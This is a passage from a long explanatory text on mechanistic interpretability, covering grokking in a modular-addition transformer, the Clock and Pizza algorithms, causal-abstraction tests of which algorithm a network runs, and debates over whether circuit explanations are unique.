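In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal version of such a search. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives each one a weight that halves with every additional bit of length. A program that is ten bits shorter therefore counts 1,024 times as much. For a large set of sums, a short program that adds by carrying digits would far outweigh a long table of answers. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, and even approximations are too slow to be practical. The hypothesis is that gradient descent finds similar programs by making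 small changes to a network's continuous weights.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from networks whose learned solutions researchers have worked out. One network first memorised sums on a clock face and much later switched to a general method, a change known as grokking. In an image-recognition network, a unit that responds to dogs' heads gets its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts and fur, and the network reuses simple parts, such as edge detectors, to recognise many kinds of object. The hypothesis would also explain why networks with far more weights than they need to memorise their training data often generalise well.

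Such cases show that training can find compact methods, but not that it usually does. Researchers have fully worked out only a few networks, and they are more likely to succeed with tidy ones. The skull is a counterexample to any strong version of the hypothesis, because a much more orderly solution existed in the same architecture and SGD did not find it. Supporters reply that a network may look messy only because we are examining the wrong units. Someone who studied a games console one transistor at a time would also see a mess, although the console runs a program. This is a fair warning against concluding too much from disorder, but without a way to identify the program, the same reply could be made about any network.

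The hypothesis also needs a definition of "simple". Simon and colleagues list several candidates, including the length of the shortest program, the size of a circuit and the size of the weights, and treat it as an open question whether deep learning minimises any of them. Different definitions can rank solutions differently, even in the two-weight model. The solution (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squared weights, but (2, 0) has fewer nonzero weights.

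## Finding the learned solution in a small network

The network that first memorised sums and later switched to a general method is one of the few whose learned solution people have worked out in detail. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered this solution from the network's weights and activations in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability.

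The network's task is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock add this way, with a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues used a modulus of 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113.

### What the researchers wrote down

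| Level | What Nanda and colleagues chose |
|---|---|
| Architecture | A transformer with one layer, four attention heads, 512 relu units and token vectors of length 128. It reads "a b =" and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. |
| Training problem | 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, with cross-entropy as the loss |
| Training algorithm | 40,000 steps of AdamW, each using all the training sums, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1 |

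Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, here by a tenth of a per cent, whether or not this lowers the loss.

The table includes nothing about circles, waves or trigonometry. The network receives each number as a separate token rather than as a quantity. The architecture has about 227,000 weights, enough to memorise the 3,831 or so training sums.

### Waves in the weights

Nanda and colleagues began with the table of token vectors. For any one of the 128 positions in these vectors, we can list the values for tokens 0 to 112. A Fourier transform rewrites this list as a sum of waves, where a wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the 113 tokens. There are 56 possible frequencies, and a list of random numbers would normally contain all of them. In the trained network, only six had a substantial size.

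The same regularity appeared in later computations. One head's attention to the first number rose and fell with frequency 35, and one ReLU unit's activation with frequency 42. The final scores contained just five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Later parts of the network made no significant use of the sixth frequency in the token vectors, so a clear pattern in the weights isn't enough to show that the network relies on it.

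Researchers can also miss a pattern by looking for the wrong kind. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network trained on modular multiplication learned to multiply by adding exponents. With a modulus of 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which covers every number except 0. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, we can multiply them by adding 2 and 3 and looking up the fifth power, which is 5. Such networks had seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition, but this was a result of listing the tokens in their usual order. When the researchers used a transform suited to the order of the powers, they found a few clean frequencies.

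### Adding by rotation

Waves suggest circles, because the two coordinates of a point moving steadily around a circle are a cosine wave and a sine wave. Nanda and colleagues' hypothesis was that the network places each number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for one of the five frequencies k, and adds numbers by adding angles. The network has only the coordinates of each point, but two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

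cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

A third identity compares this sum with each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The result is 1, its maximum, when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. This last step is easy for a network, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input and can be stored as weights. The first two identities are harder because they multiply one activation by another. According to Nanda and colleagues, attention and the relu units together do this multiplication.

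The score of an answer is the sum of these cosines over the five frequencies. For 50 + 80 it is

S(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(130 − c)/113)

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 1 alone, the correct answer, 17, scores 1 and its neighbour 18 scores 0.998, so a small error anywhere in the network could change the answer. A higher frequency has the same problem with a different number. With k = 14 alone, 18 scores only 0.71, but 25 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, just short of a full turn. Every frequency has near-ties, but with different answers, so adding the scores from several frequencies separates the correct answer from all the others.

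| Frequency | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 25 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total (before rounding) | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The closest competitors, 33 and 1, both score 2.59. The table weights the five frequencies equally, while the real network weights them somewhat differently.

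The hypothesis makes exact predictions about the weights. If it is right, the matrix that leads from the relu units to the scores should need only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that what remained after removing these ten was under 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size. They then measured the activations along each direction. Along the one for the cosine of frequency 14, the two largest terms were

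44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. Across the ten directions, the identities accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the activations. A sum of five cosines, each with one fitted coefficient, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in all 1.4 million scores (113 possible answers for each of the 12,769 sums).

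These particular frequencies have no special connection with addition. Because 113 is prime, each frequency arranges the same 113 points around the circle in a different order. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler network, without attention, to explain how training selects frequencies. At the start of training, the random weights of each relu unit contain a little of every frequency. Within each unit, the frequency that starts out largest and best aligned between the incoming and outgoing weights grows exponentially faster than the rest. Each unit ends up with a single frequency and gives a noisy signal about the answer. The units that share a frequency are spread evenly around its circle, so most of their errors cancel when the network adds their signals, as in a majority vote. He, Wang and colleagues proved parts of this account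 for a simplified version of training and observed the same patterns in ordinary relu networks.

### Removing parts and measuring the damage

A formula can match a network's activations without describing how the network computes its answers. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced or deleted parts of the computation and measured the loss again.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
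| Replace 433 of the 512 relu units with formulas that use one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of the units' activations that match cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) | 0.00000006 |
| Delete everything from the scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions between the relu units and the scores | 0.00000012 |
| Delete those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

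They also deleted frequencies from the scores one at a time. Deleting any of the five raised the loss considerably, but deleting any other frequency did not raise it.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of ln 113, or 4.73, and without the ten directions this network's loss is even higher. The improvements in the middle rows are small in absolute terms, because with a loss of 0.00000024 the network already gives the correct answer a probability of about 99.99998 per cent. But these rows do show that the network doesn't need anything the hypothesis leaves out.

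Some details remain approximate. Nanda and colleagues counted a unit as well fitted if one frequency explained over 85 per cent of its variation. By this standard, the formulas fitted 433 units well and 79 poorly. The experiments show that the network depends on the five frequencies, but they provide less evidence about how attention and the relu units divide the multiplication between them, and later researchers have disagreed about this. A separate question is whether some other description could pass the same tests.

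### What happened before the jump

Nanda and colleagues chose this network because it shows grokking, the late jump from memorising to generalising. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), OpenAI researchers reported grokking in January 2022 after accidentally training some networks for much longer than usual. In the modulo-113 network, accuracy on the training sums quickly reached 100 per cent. Accuracy on the other sums stayed low for thousands of steps, then rose to nearly 100 per cent at around step 10,000.

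Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them in earlier versions and check whether the network learned to add as suddenly as its accuracy curve suggests. They defined two measures. The first is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, which shows how well the rotation method works by itself. The second is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed, which shows how well the network performs without that method.

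| Training steps | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without the five frequencies | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network memorised sums for the first 1,400 steps. Over the next 8,000 steps, the rotation method grew and the network came to depend on it even for sums it had already memorised, though its accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy jumped only at the end, as the memorised part disappeared and stopped interfering with the answers.

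The training sums, loss, architecture and update rule stayed the same throughout, and after the first phase the network made almost no mistakes on the training sums. Only the weights changed, and this changed the method the network used. "A one-layer transformer trained with AdamW to add modulo 113" describes the network equally well at step 1,400, when it gets most new sums wrong, and at step 14,000, when it gets almost all of them right.

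Weight decay seems to have driven the change. With the training loss almost at zero, the slope of the loss had little effect, but weight decay continued to shrink the weights. The rotation method fits the training sums with smaller weights than memorisation does, so it gradually replaced memorisation. Similarly, in the two-weight model that had to output 2 for the input (1, 1), weight decay would slowly pull a solution such as (2.5, −0.5) towards the weights (1, 1), which are smaller and fit the example just as well. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, lower weight decay delayed grokking, and without weight decay or some other form of regularisation it did not happen. Other researchers have reported grokking without explicit regularisation, so weight decay may not be the only cause.

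*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes a more general version of this explanation, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the generalising circuit needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. In 2023, Varma and colleagues used this to predict that a network that had grokked would return to memorising if trained further on a small enough set of examples. They then observed this, which supports the explanation better than fitting an already known curve would.

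More recent work adds detail to this account without overturning it. Work by He and colleagues also divides grokking into three stages, one of memorisation and two of generalisation. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) tested whether a network can improve while its training loss stays flat. In one set of 20 runs with a modulus of 23, accuracy on new sums passed 50 per cent in every run, although the training loss was no lower than at the start of the period. In another set of 20 runs, the accuracy threshold was 90 per cent, and only 10 runs met the condition. The researchers had required 18 in advance. The network can therefore improve while the loss stays flat, but this does not always happen.

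Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, estimated this from 384 combinations of settings for networks without attention:

T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

Here T is the time until the network generalises, H the width of its layers, D the amount of training data, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data makes grokking happen about four times sooner, while doubling the width makes it happen only about 1.2 times sooner. The formula accounts for 73 per cent of the variation in timing (on a logarithmic scale). It gives the time at which grokking happens but doesn't describe the method that the network learns.

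### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the rotation method the Clock and asked whether networks always learn it. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, training both to add modulo 59. With constant attention, the attention layer just adds the two numbers' vectors, so it can't multiply activations as the Clock requires. Both networks still learned to add perfectly, and both placed the numbers on circles.

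Zhong and colleagues found that the network with constant attention used another method, which they called the Pizza. It uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies towards 3 o'clock, and the midpoint between 7 and 11 lies towards 9 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 6 (modulo 12), and the midpoint of every other pair with that sum is on the same line through the centre. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices, and the network only has to determine which pair the midpoint is in.

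For this it needs absolute values, which make opposite slices equivalent. A pair of relu units can compute each one. If t is the direction of the midpoint, then

|cos(t)| − |sin(t)| ≈ cos(2t)

and 2t is the angle of the sum. The method has a weakness, however. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. In general, the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and this distance is the difference between the two formulas:

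Clock score: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined used mainly the frequencies 3, 17 and 44. If these have equal weight, the formulas give the following scores for the correct answer, 50, to two sums:

| Sum (modulo 59) | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 25 + 25 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 + 40 | 3 | 0.91 |

A Clock gives the correct answer the same score for both sums. A Pizza gives it a much lower score for 10 + 40, and with frequency 3 alone the score would be only 0.08. Using several frequencies widens a Pizza's margin, and each frequency also covers pairs for which another gives the correct answer a score near zero.

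Zhong and colleagues checked their account in three ways. First, they isolated one circle at a time and compared the network's scores with both formulas. For the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula 75 per cent. Second, they measured whether the same small change to either number's vector affects a score in the same way. The effects should match if the network adds the vectors, but generally not if it multiplies them, because the slope of x·y with respect to x is y. On a scale where 100 per cent means identical effects, the network with constant attention scored 99 per cent and the standard one 33 per cent. Third, they deleted circles. With one circle left, the Pizza network answered 32.8 per cent of sums correctly and failed completely at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it was 91.4 per cent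 accurate and the Clock network was 100 per cent accurate.

Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza, and those with mostly ordinary attention the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher proportion of ordinary attention. The researchers suggest that widening a network improves its linear layers more than its attention. Near the transition, a single network may use the Clock for some circles and the Pizza for others.

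These two methods don't cover every network. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned to add perfectly had token vectors in clean circles, and among networks with two to four layers the share was 6 to 12 per cent. In the others, Zhong and colleagues found lines and three-dimensional curves, which they did not explain. Their criterion for a circle was strict, so some of these networks may also work mainly with waves.

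### One algorithm or two

If small changes in design lead to different algorithms even for a task this simple, understanding one network may help little with the next. Many researchers hope instead for universality, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data should develop similar solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are consistent with universality because both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

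They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits one modular problem into several smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 times 13. If the answer to a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

A prime such as 113 can't be split like this, but each frequency still narrows down the answer approximately. For 50 + 80, frequency 14 gives its highest score to the answer, 17, then to 9 and 25, then to 1 and 33, in steps of eight. Frequency 41 moves in steps of 11, so its next highest scores after 17 go to 6 and 28. McCracken and colleagues call the group of numbers that a frequency scores highly an approximate coset. In their abstract algorithm, a network uses a few frequencies, finds the approximate coset that contains the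 answer for each, and outputs the number that fits them all best.

They also worked out how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network adds up m randomly chosen frequencies with equal weight, and n is the modulus. The correct answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With a modulus of n = 113, a probability of 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough. Making the modulus ten times as large raises this only to eight. McCracken and colleagues trained Clock, Pizza and plain networks on many moduli, and the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. When the modulus was 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that match its divisors. These results support the idea that the networks share a strategy. Networks with a single layer of ReLU units and no trainable token vectors are an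 exception. They learn all the frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connected points. One programmer may implement it with a queue and another with a linked list, but both programs are breadth-first search. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza can be different circuits that implement the same algorithm.

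Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the two kinds of network compute almost the same thing in detail. Using the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, they plotted the combined inputs to all the relu units of one frequency for every pair of numbers. A Clock should produce points on the rim of a circle, while a Pizza should fill the disc because its midpoints lie inside the circle. Both networks produced filled discs, and both responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which was supposed to distinguish the Pizza. After training 703 networks of each design, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

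Their own measurements make "nearly the same" less clear. The two designs differed by a small but statistically significant amount on their new measure, and by a large amount on Zhong and colleagues' measure of whether changes to the two numbers have the same effect. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some units in the standard transformer respond directly to the sum a + b, as in a Clock, and they describe attention there as a weak form of multiplication. This evidence fits a difference of degree, with the standard transformer less Clock-like than Zhong and colleagues thought but still different from the network with constant attention.

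Whether this makes one algorithm or two depends on how much detail belongs to an algorithm.

| Description | Do the Clock and Pizza networks share it? |
|---|---|
| It gives the right answer to every sum. | Yes, and so would a table of all the answers |
| It combines several frequencies and picks the answer that fits them best. | Yes, but a table doesn't |
| Its confidence depends on the difference between a and b. | To different degrees |
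| It uses the frequencies 3, 17 and 44. | Not necessarily, and two Pizza networks may also differ |

The top row is too coarse to describe a method, and under the bottom row almost every training run would count as a new algorithm. McCracken and colleagues place their algorithm at Marr's computational level. But their description excludes a lookup table that computes the same function, so it seems better to treat it as a broad description at the algorithmic level.

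Sun and Toneva (2026) reach a similar view more formally in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, arguing that defining "the same algorithm" without first choosing a level of abstraction leads to absurd results. They also built transformers by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six methods sort the list and two count its entries. They made 100 networks for each method and compared the networks' activations, using a score that is close to 1 when two methods can't be told apart by their activations. Different sorting methods had an average score of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting methods. The score could therefore be used both to tell individual methods apart and to see that the sorting methods were more like each other than like the counting methods.

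Researchers now often state which level they mean. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts two networks as having the same algorithm if both use waves to add. Under that definition, its experiments show that the rule for updating the weights can determine how many ReLU units implement the algorithm, from a small group to nearly all of them. A narrower definition would have classified the same results as many different algorithms. A broad definition also makes it easier to compare small networks with large ones. For example, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses one group of 28 units to add plain numbers, months and weekdays.

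How much detail we need depends on what we want to predict. If we know that a network combines several frequencies with a good margin, we can predict that it will correctly add pairs it never saw in training. To predict which sums will fail first when we delete a circle, we also need to know how strongly the network's scores depend on a − b, which differs between the Clock and the Pizza.

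## Checking that the algorithm found is the one the network runs

The Clock and the Pizza both give the right answer to every sum, so you can't tell from correct answers alone which method a network uses. Much simpler tasks have the same problem. A network that adds three numbers might add the first two and then the third, add the last two first, add all three in one step, or look up each answer in a table.

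*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains how to test a hypothesis about which algorithm a network runs. Its example is an imaginary network that adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9, called x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network computes x + y before it adds z.

### Unusual inputs

The easiest test is to try inputs unlike those in training. A correct answer to 12 + 12 + 0 rules out a table of the training sums, but it doesn't show which method of addition the network uses, because every such method gives 24.

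Mistakes can be more informative. Suppose the part of the network that holds the first partial sum can't represent anything above 18, the largest value it needed in training. If the network adds x and y first, it will give 18 for 12 + 12 + 0 and 24 for 0 + 12 + 12. If it adds y and z first, it will give 24 for the first problem and 18 for the second. When a network makes no revealing mistakes, researchers have to look inside it.

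One way to look for x + y in a network is to train a smaller model, called a probe, to predict it from the activations at some place in the network. If the probe succeeds, those activations contain the information, but the network may not be using it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues built a network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

### Swapping activations

An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses the information at a place L that supposedly holds x + y. We run the network on 1 + 2 + 3, then on 4 + 5 + 6, and save the activations at L from the second run. Then we run 1 + 2 + 3 again, replacing the activations at L with the saved ones. If the hypothesis is right, the network adds 9 and 3 and answers 12.

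This swap is a poor test because the answer would also be 12 if L held y + z or x + z. Each number in the second sum is 3 larger than the one it replaces. Using 4 + 6 + 9 as the second sum gives a different answer for each possibility.

| What L holds | Answer after a swap from 4 + 5 + 6 | Answer after a swap from 4 + 6 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
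| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| Information the network doesn't use | 6 | 6 |

Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore require the network to give the answer the algorithm predicts for every pair of inputs, which here means a million swaps. For larger tasks, researchers usually test a sample of swaps and report the *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share that produce the predicted answer.

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if each of its steps matches a separate part of the network, and changing a value in one always has the same effect as the corresponding change in the other. This is stricter than requiring the same outputs, but it still allows some surprising matches. For example, L might consist of two units, one holding x and the other y, with the output unit adding both to z in one step. Replacing both units' values with those from another input always gives the predicted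 answer, even though the network never computes x + y separately. The definition permits this because one variable in the algorithm may correspond to a group of units. We can test whether L holds only the sum by comparing its activations for 4 + 5 and 3 + 6, which should be identical if it does.

A network can also hold the sum in a form that swapping single units would miss. Write s for x + y, and suppose that two units hold

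u = 2s + 3z, v = s + 2z

and that the output is u − v, which equals s + z. For 1 + 2 + 3, u is 15 and v is 9. Swapping in u from 4 + 6 + 9 gives the answer 38, and swapping in v gives −13, so neither unit seems to hold anything sensible. But 2u − 3v is always equal to s. If we change s from 3 to 10 and keep z at 3, u becomes 29 and v becomes 16, and the network answers 13, as the hypothesis predicts.

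Researchers have needed this kind of conversion for real networks. One task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives an example of a hand-built network in which groups of units correspond directly to these steps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a trained network for which no such grouping worked. Researchers found the steps only after rotating the space of activations, which means taking new combinations of units like 2u − 3v.

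Swapping can also provide evidence against a hypothesis. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with words such as "every" and "no". A model based on BERT, an early transformer, was 88 per cent accurate, and a recurrent network 46 per cent. Using swaps, the researchers found that the BERT model partly followed a tree-shaped algorithm that combines the relations between words into relations between phrases, but they found no such structure in the recurrent network.

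### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Passing these tests would be more convincing if only one explanation could pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether this is so, using networks small enough to try every possibility. Their first network computes exclusive or and has two hidden layers of three units each. They searched for explanations in two ways.

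First, they searched for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is deleted, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed the ways of assigning a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", to every unit so that the operations fitted the activations. They found an average of 536 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

Second, they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that matched their steps. Both passed the swapping test perfectly, and they found 159 ways in total to place the two algorithms in the network.

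Larger networks had more explanations. Going from two to five units per hidden layer raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 under the first method and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one match under the first method, and fewer than 2 per cent did under the second. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

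Not all of these explanations disagree about much. In one network, Méloux and colleagues matched the same two units with both of these formulas:

(a or b) and not (a and b)

not ((a and b) or not (a or b))

The formulas are logically equivalent step by step. They differ in whether a unit's high activation stands for "a and b" or its opposite, and few people would call that a different algorithm. But the same network also had two different units that could each be matched with "a or b", which is a real difference in where the step takes place. The totals exaggerate how many different methods were found, but they show that several candidates can pass the tests.

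Redundancy is one reason why more than one circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Suppose a network answers yes if pathway A or pathway B is active, and both always are. Either pathway alone preserves the behaviour, so there are two equally simple circuits, and choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. Deleting only one pathway has no effect, which might suggest that neither matters. A more complete description is that the network has both pathways, and deleting them together would reveal this.

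Méloux and colleagues were cautious about larger networks, where nobody can list every explanation, but they found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Later research has found similar ambiguity in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model sees, for example, "A B C D", then "A B C", and must continue with D. They varied how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights.

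The circuits for copying rare and common tokens contained different connections, but Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the search had found different samples of one mechanism. Connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeating the search with the same kind of token gave different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them.

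When researchers score a circuit, they often keep every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that the search rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by as much as 85 percentage points.

Other work suggests that the ambiguity varies. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of units in language models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer but less common when it was confident. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), reasonable changes to the analysis also produced different circuits, but these were not interchangeable. Researchers who find two circuits therefore have to test each one in the other's conditions to tell whether the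 model has two methods.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

In the example with u and v, a simple formula was enough to find s. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the conversion can be any reversible function, however complicated, the swapping test becomes trivial, because almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the same task.

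The proof assumes that the network solves the task and is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every input produces different activations in each layer, and that each possible answer can be reached from some activations in every layer. A complicated enough conversion can then identify the input from its activations, compute the value that the algorithm would have at that step, and produce new activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. This means that the conversion carries out the computation we wanted to attribute to the network.

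Sutter and colleagues then trained reversible neural networks to act as such conversions. On the task with two pairs of objects, a small network with random weights reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent. They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and chooses the other name. With a complicated conversion, this algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights, although those models couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it applies only to networks that solve the task.

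With linear conversions, which use only weighted sums like 2u − 3v, the largest model came close to a perfect match only after full training. This is a reason to limit the test to linear conversions, as many researchers do, but the limited test would miss any information the network might hold in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues call this choice a dilemma, because nobody has a principled rule for how complicated a conversion may be. Even linear conversions sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task.

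Testing the conversion on inputs left out of its training may partly solve this problem. In another of their experiments, accuracy was low on names that had not appeared in training, apparently because the conversion had learned facts about particular names instead of a general step that the model performs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard's reply centres on this kind of generalisation. They compare the theorem to an old philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that even a very simple object can count as running a program if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements every algorithm that matches it under some conversion, since we can use the conversion to control the network. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what happens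 with new inputs.

They give the example of a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike in the sense described above. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, we can expect the same success with pairs of arrows. A conversion that works only for the faces already tested gives us no reason to expect this. The reply deals well with the conversion that failed on new names, but researchers can't use it to predict which conversions will generalise. It also separates two questions that people often treat as one: whether a network implements an algorithm, and whether that algorithm explains what the network does.

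### Learning speed as a definition

Some philosophers and scientists doubt that neural networks implement algorithms at all. Others look only at a network's outputs, including those for new inputs, but this can't distinguish 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1), which are equal for every x. In *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, an abstract for the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, Morrison (2024) proposes a definition based on how quickly the network learns other tasks. He thinks the search for parts of a network that match an algorithm's steps has succeeded too rarely.

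Suppose a network has learned to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. Morrison counts how many numbers in its algorithm would have to change for it to do something else.

| Method the network has learned | Changes needed for 4x + 2 | Changes needed for 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2(x + 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Four memorised answers | 4 | 4 |

For example, getting from 2(x + 1) to 4x + 4 requires changing only the 2 to a 4. Getting to 4x + 2 also requires changing the 1 to ½. Morrison trained two networks with the same architecture from different starting weights until both had learned the original task, then trained them on six new ones. One network learned 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12 faster, and the other learned 4x + 2, 8x + 2 and 12x + 2 faster. He concluded that the first doesn't implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and that the reverse is true of the second.

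Oddly, this definition makes a network's algorithm depend on its learning rule and training data. If the same trained weights learned 4x + 2 faster with SGD and 4x + 4 faster with Adam, they would count as implementing a different algorithm under each optimizer, even though every activation and output was the same before the new training. Morrison argues that such consequences are less objectionable than they seem. But the definition would make the learned solution depend partly on the training algorithm, so we could no longer ask what a finished network does without specifying how it might be trained next.

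The definition also assumes that changing fewer numbers in the algorithm takes less training. This isn't necessarily true, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights together. Learning speed seems more useful as evidence than as a definition. Vafa and colleagues did something similar when they trained their orbit network on new quantities to see whether it had learned Newton's mechanics. To predict how a network will change with more training, we need to know its learning rule anyway.

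### Measuring an explanation by a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests judging an explanation of a network by how much it shortens a proof of the network's accuracy. Without an explanation, we can prove how accurate a network is by running it on every input. If we know how it works, we may be able to cover many inputs with one argument.

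Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward step, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so a number that is larger by 3 gets about 40 times as much. The researchers devised 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different extents.

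| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the network works | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
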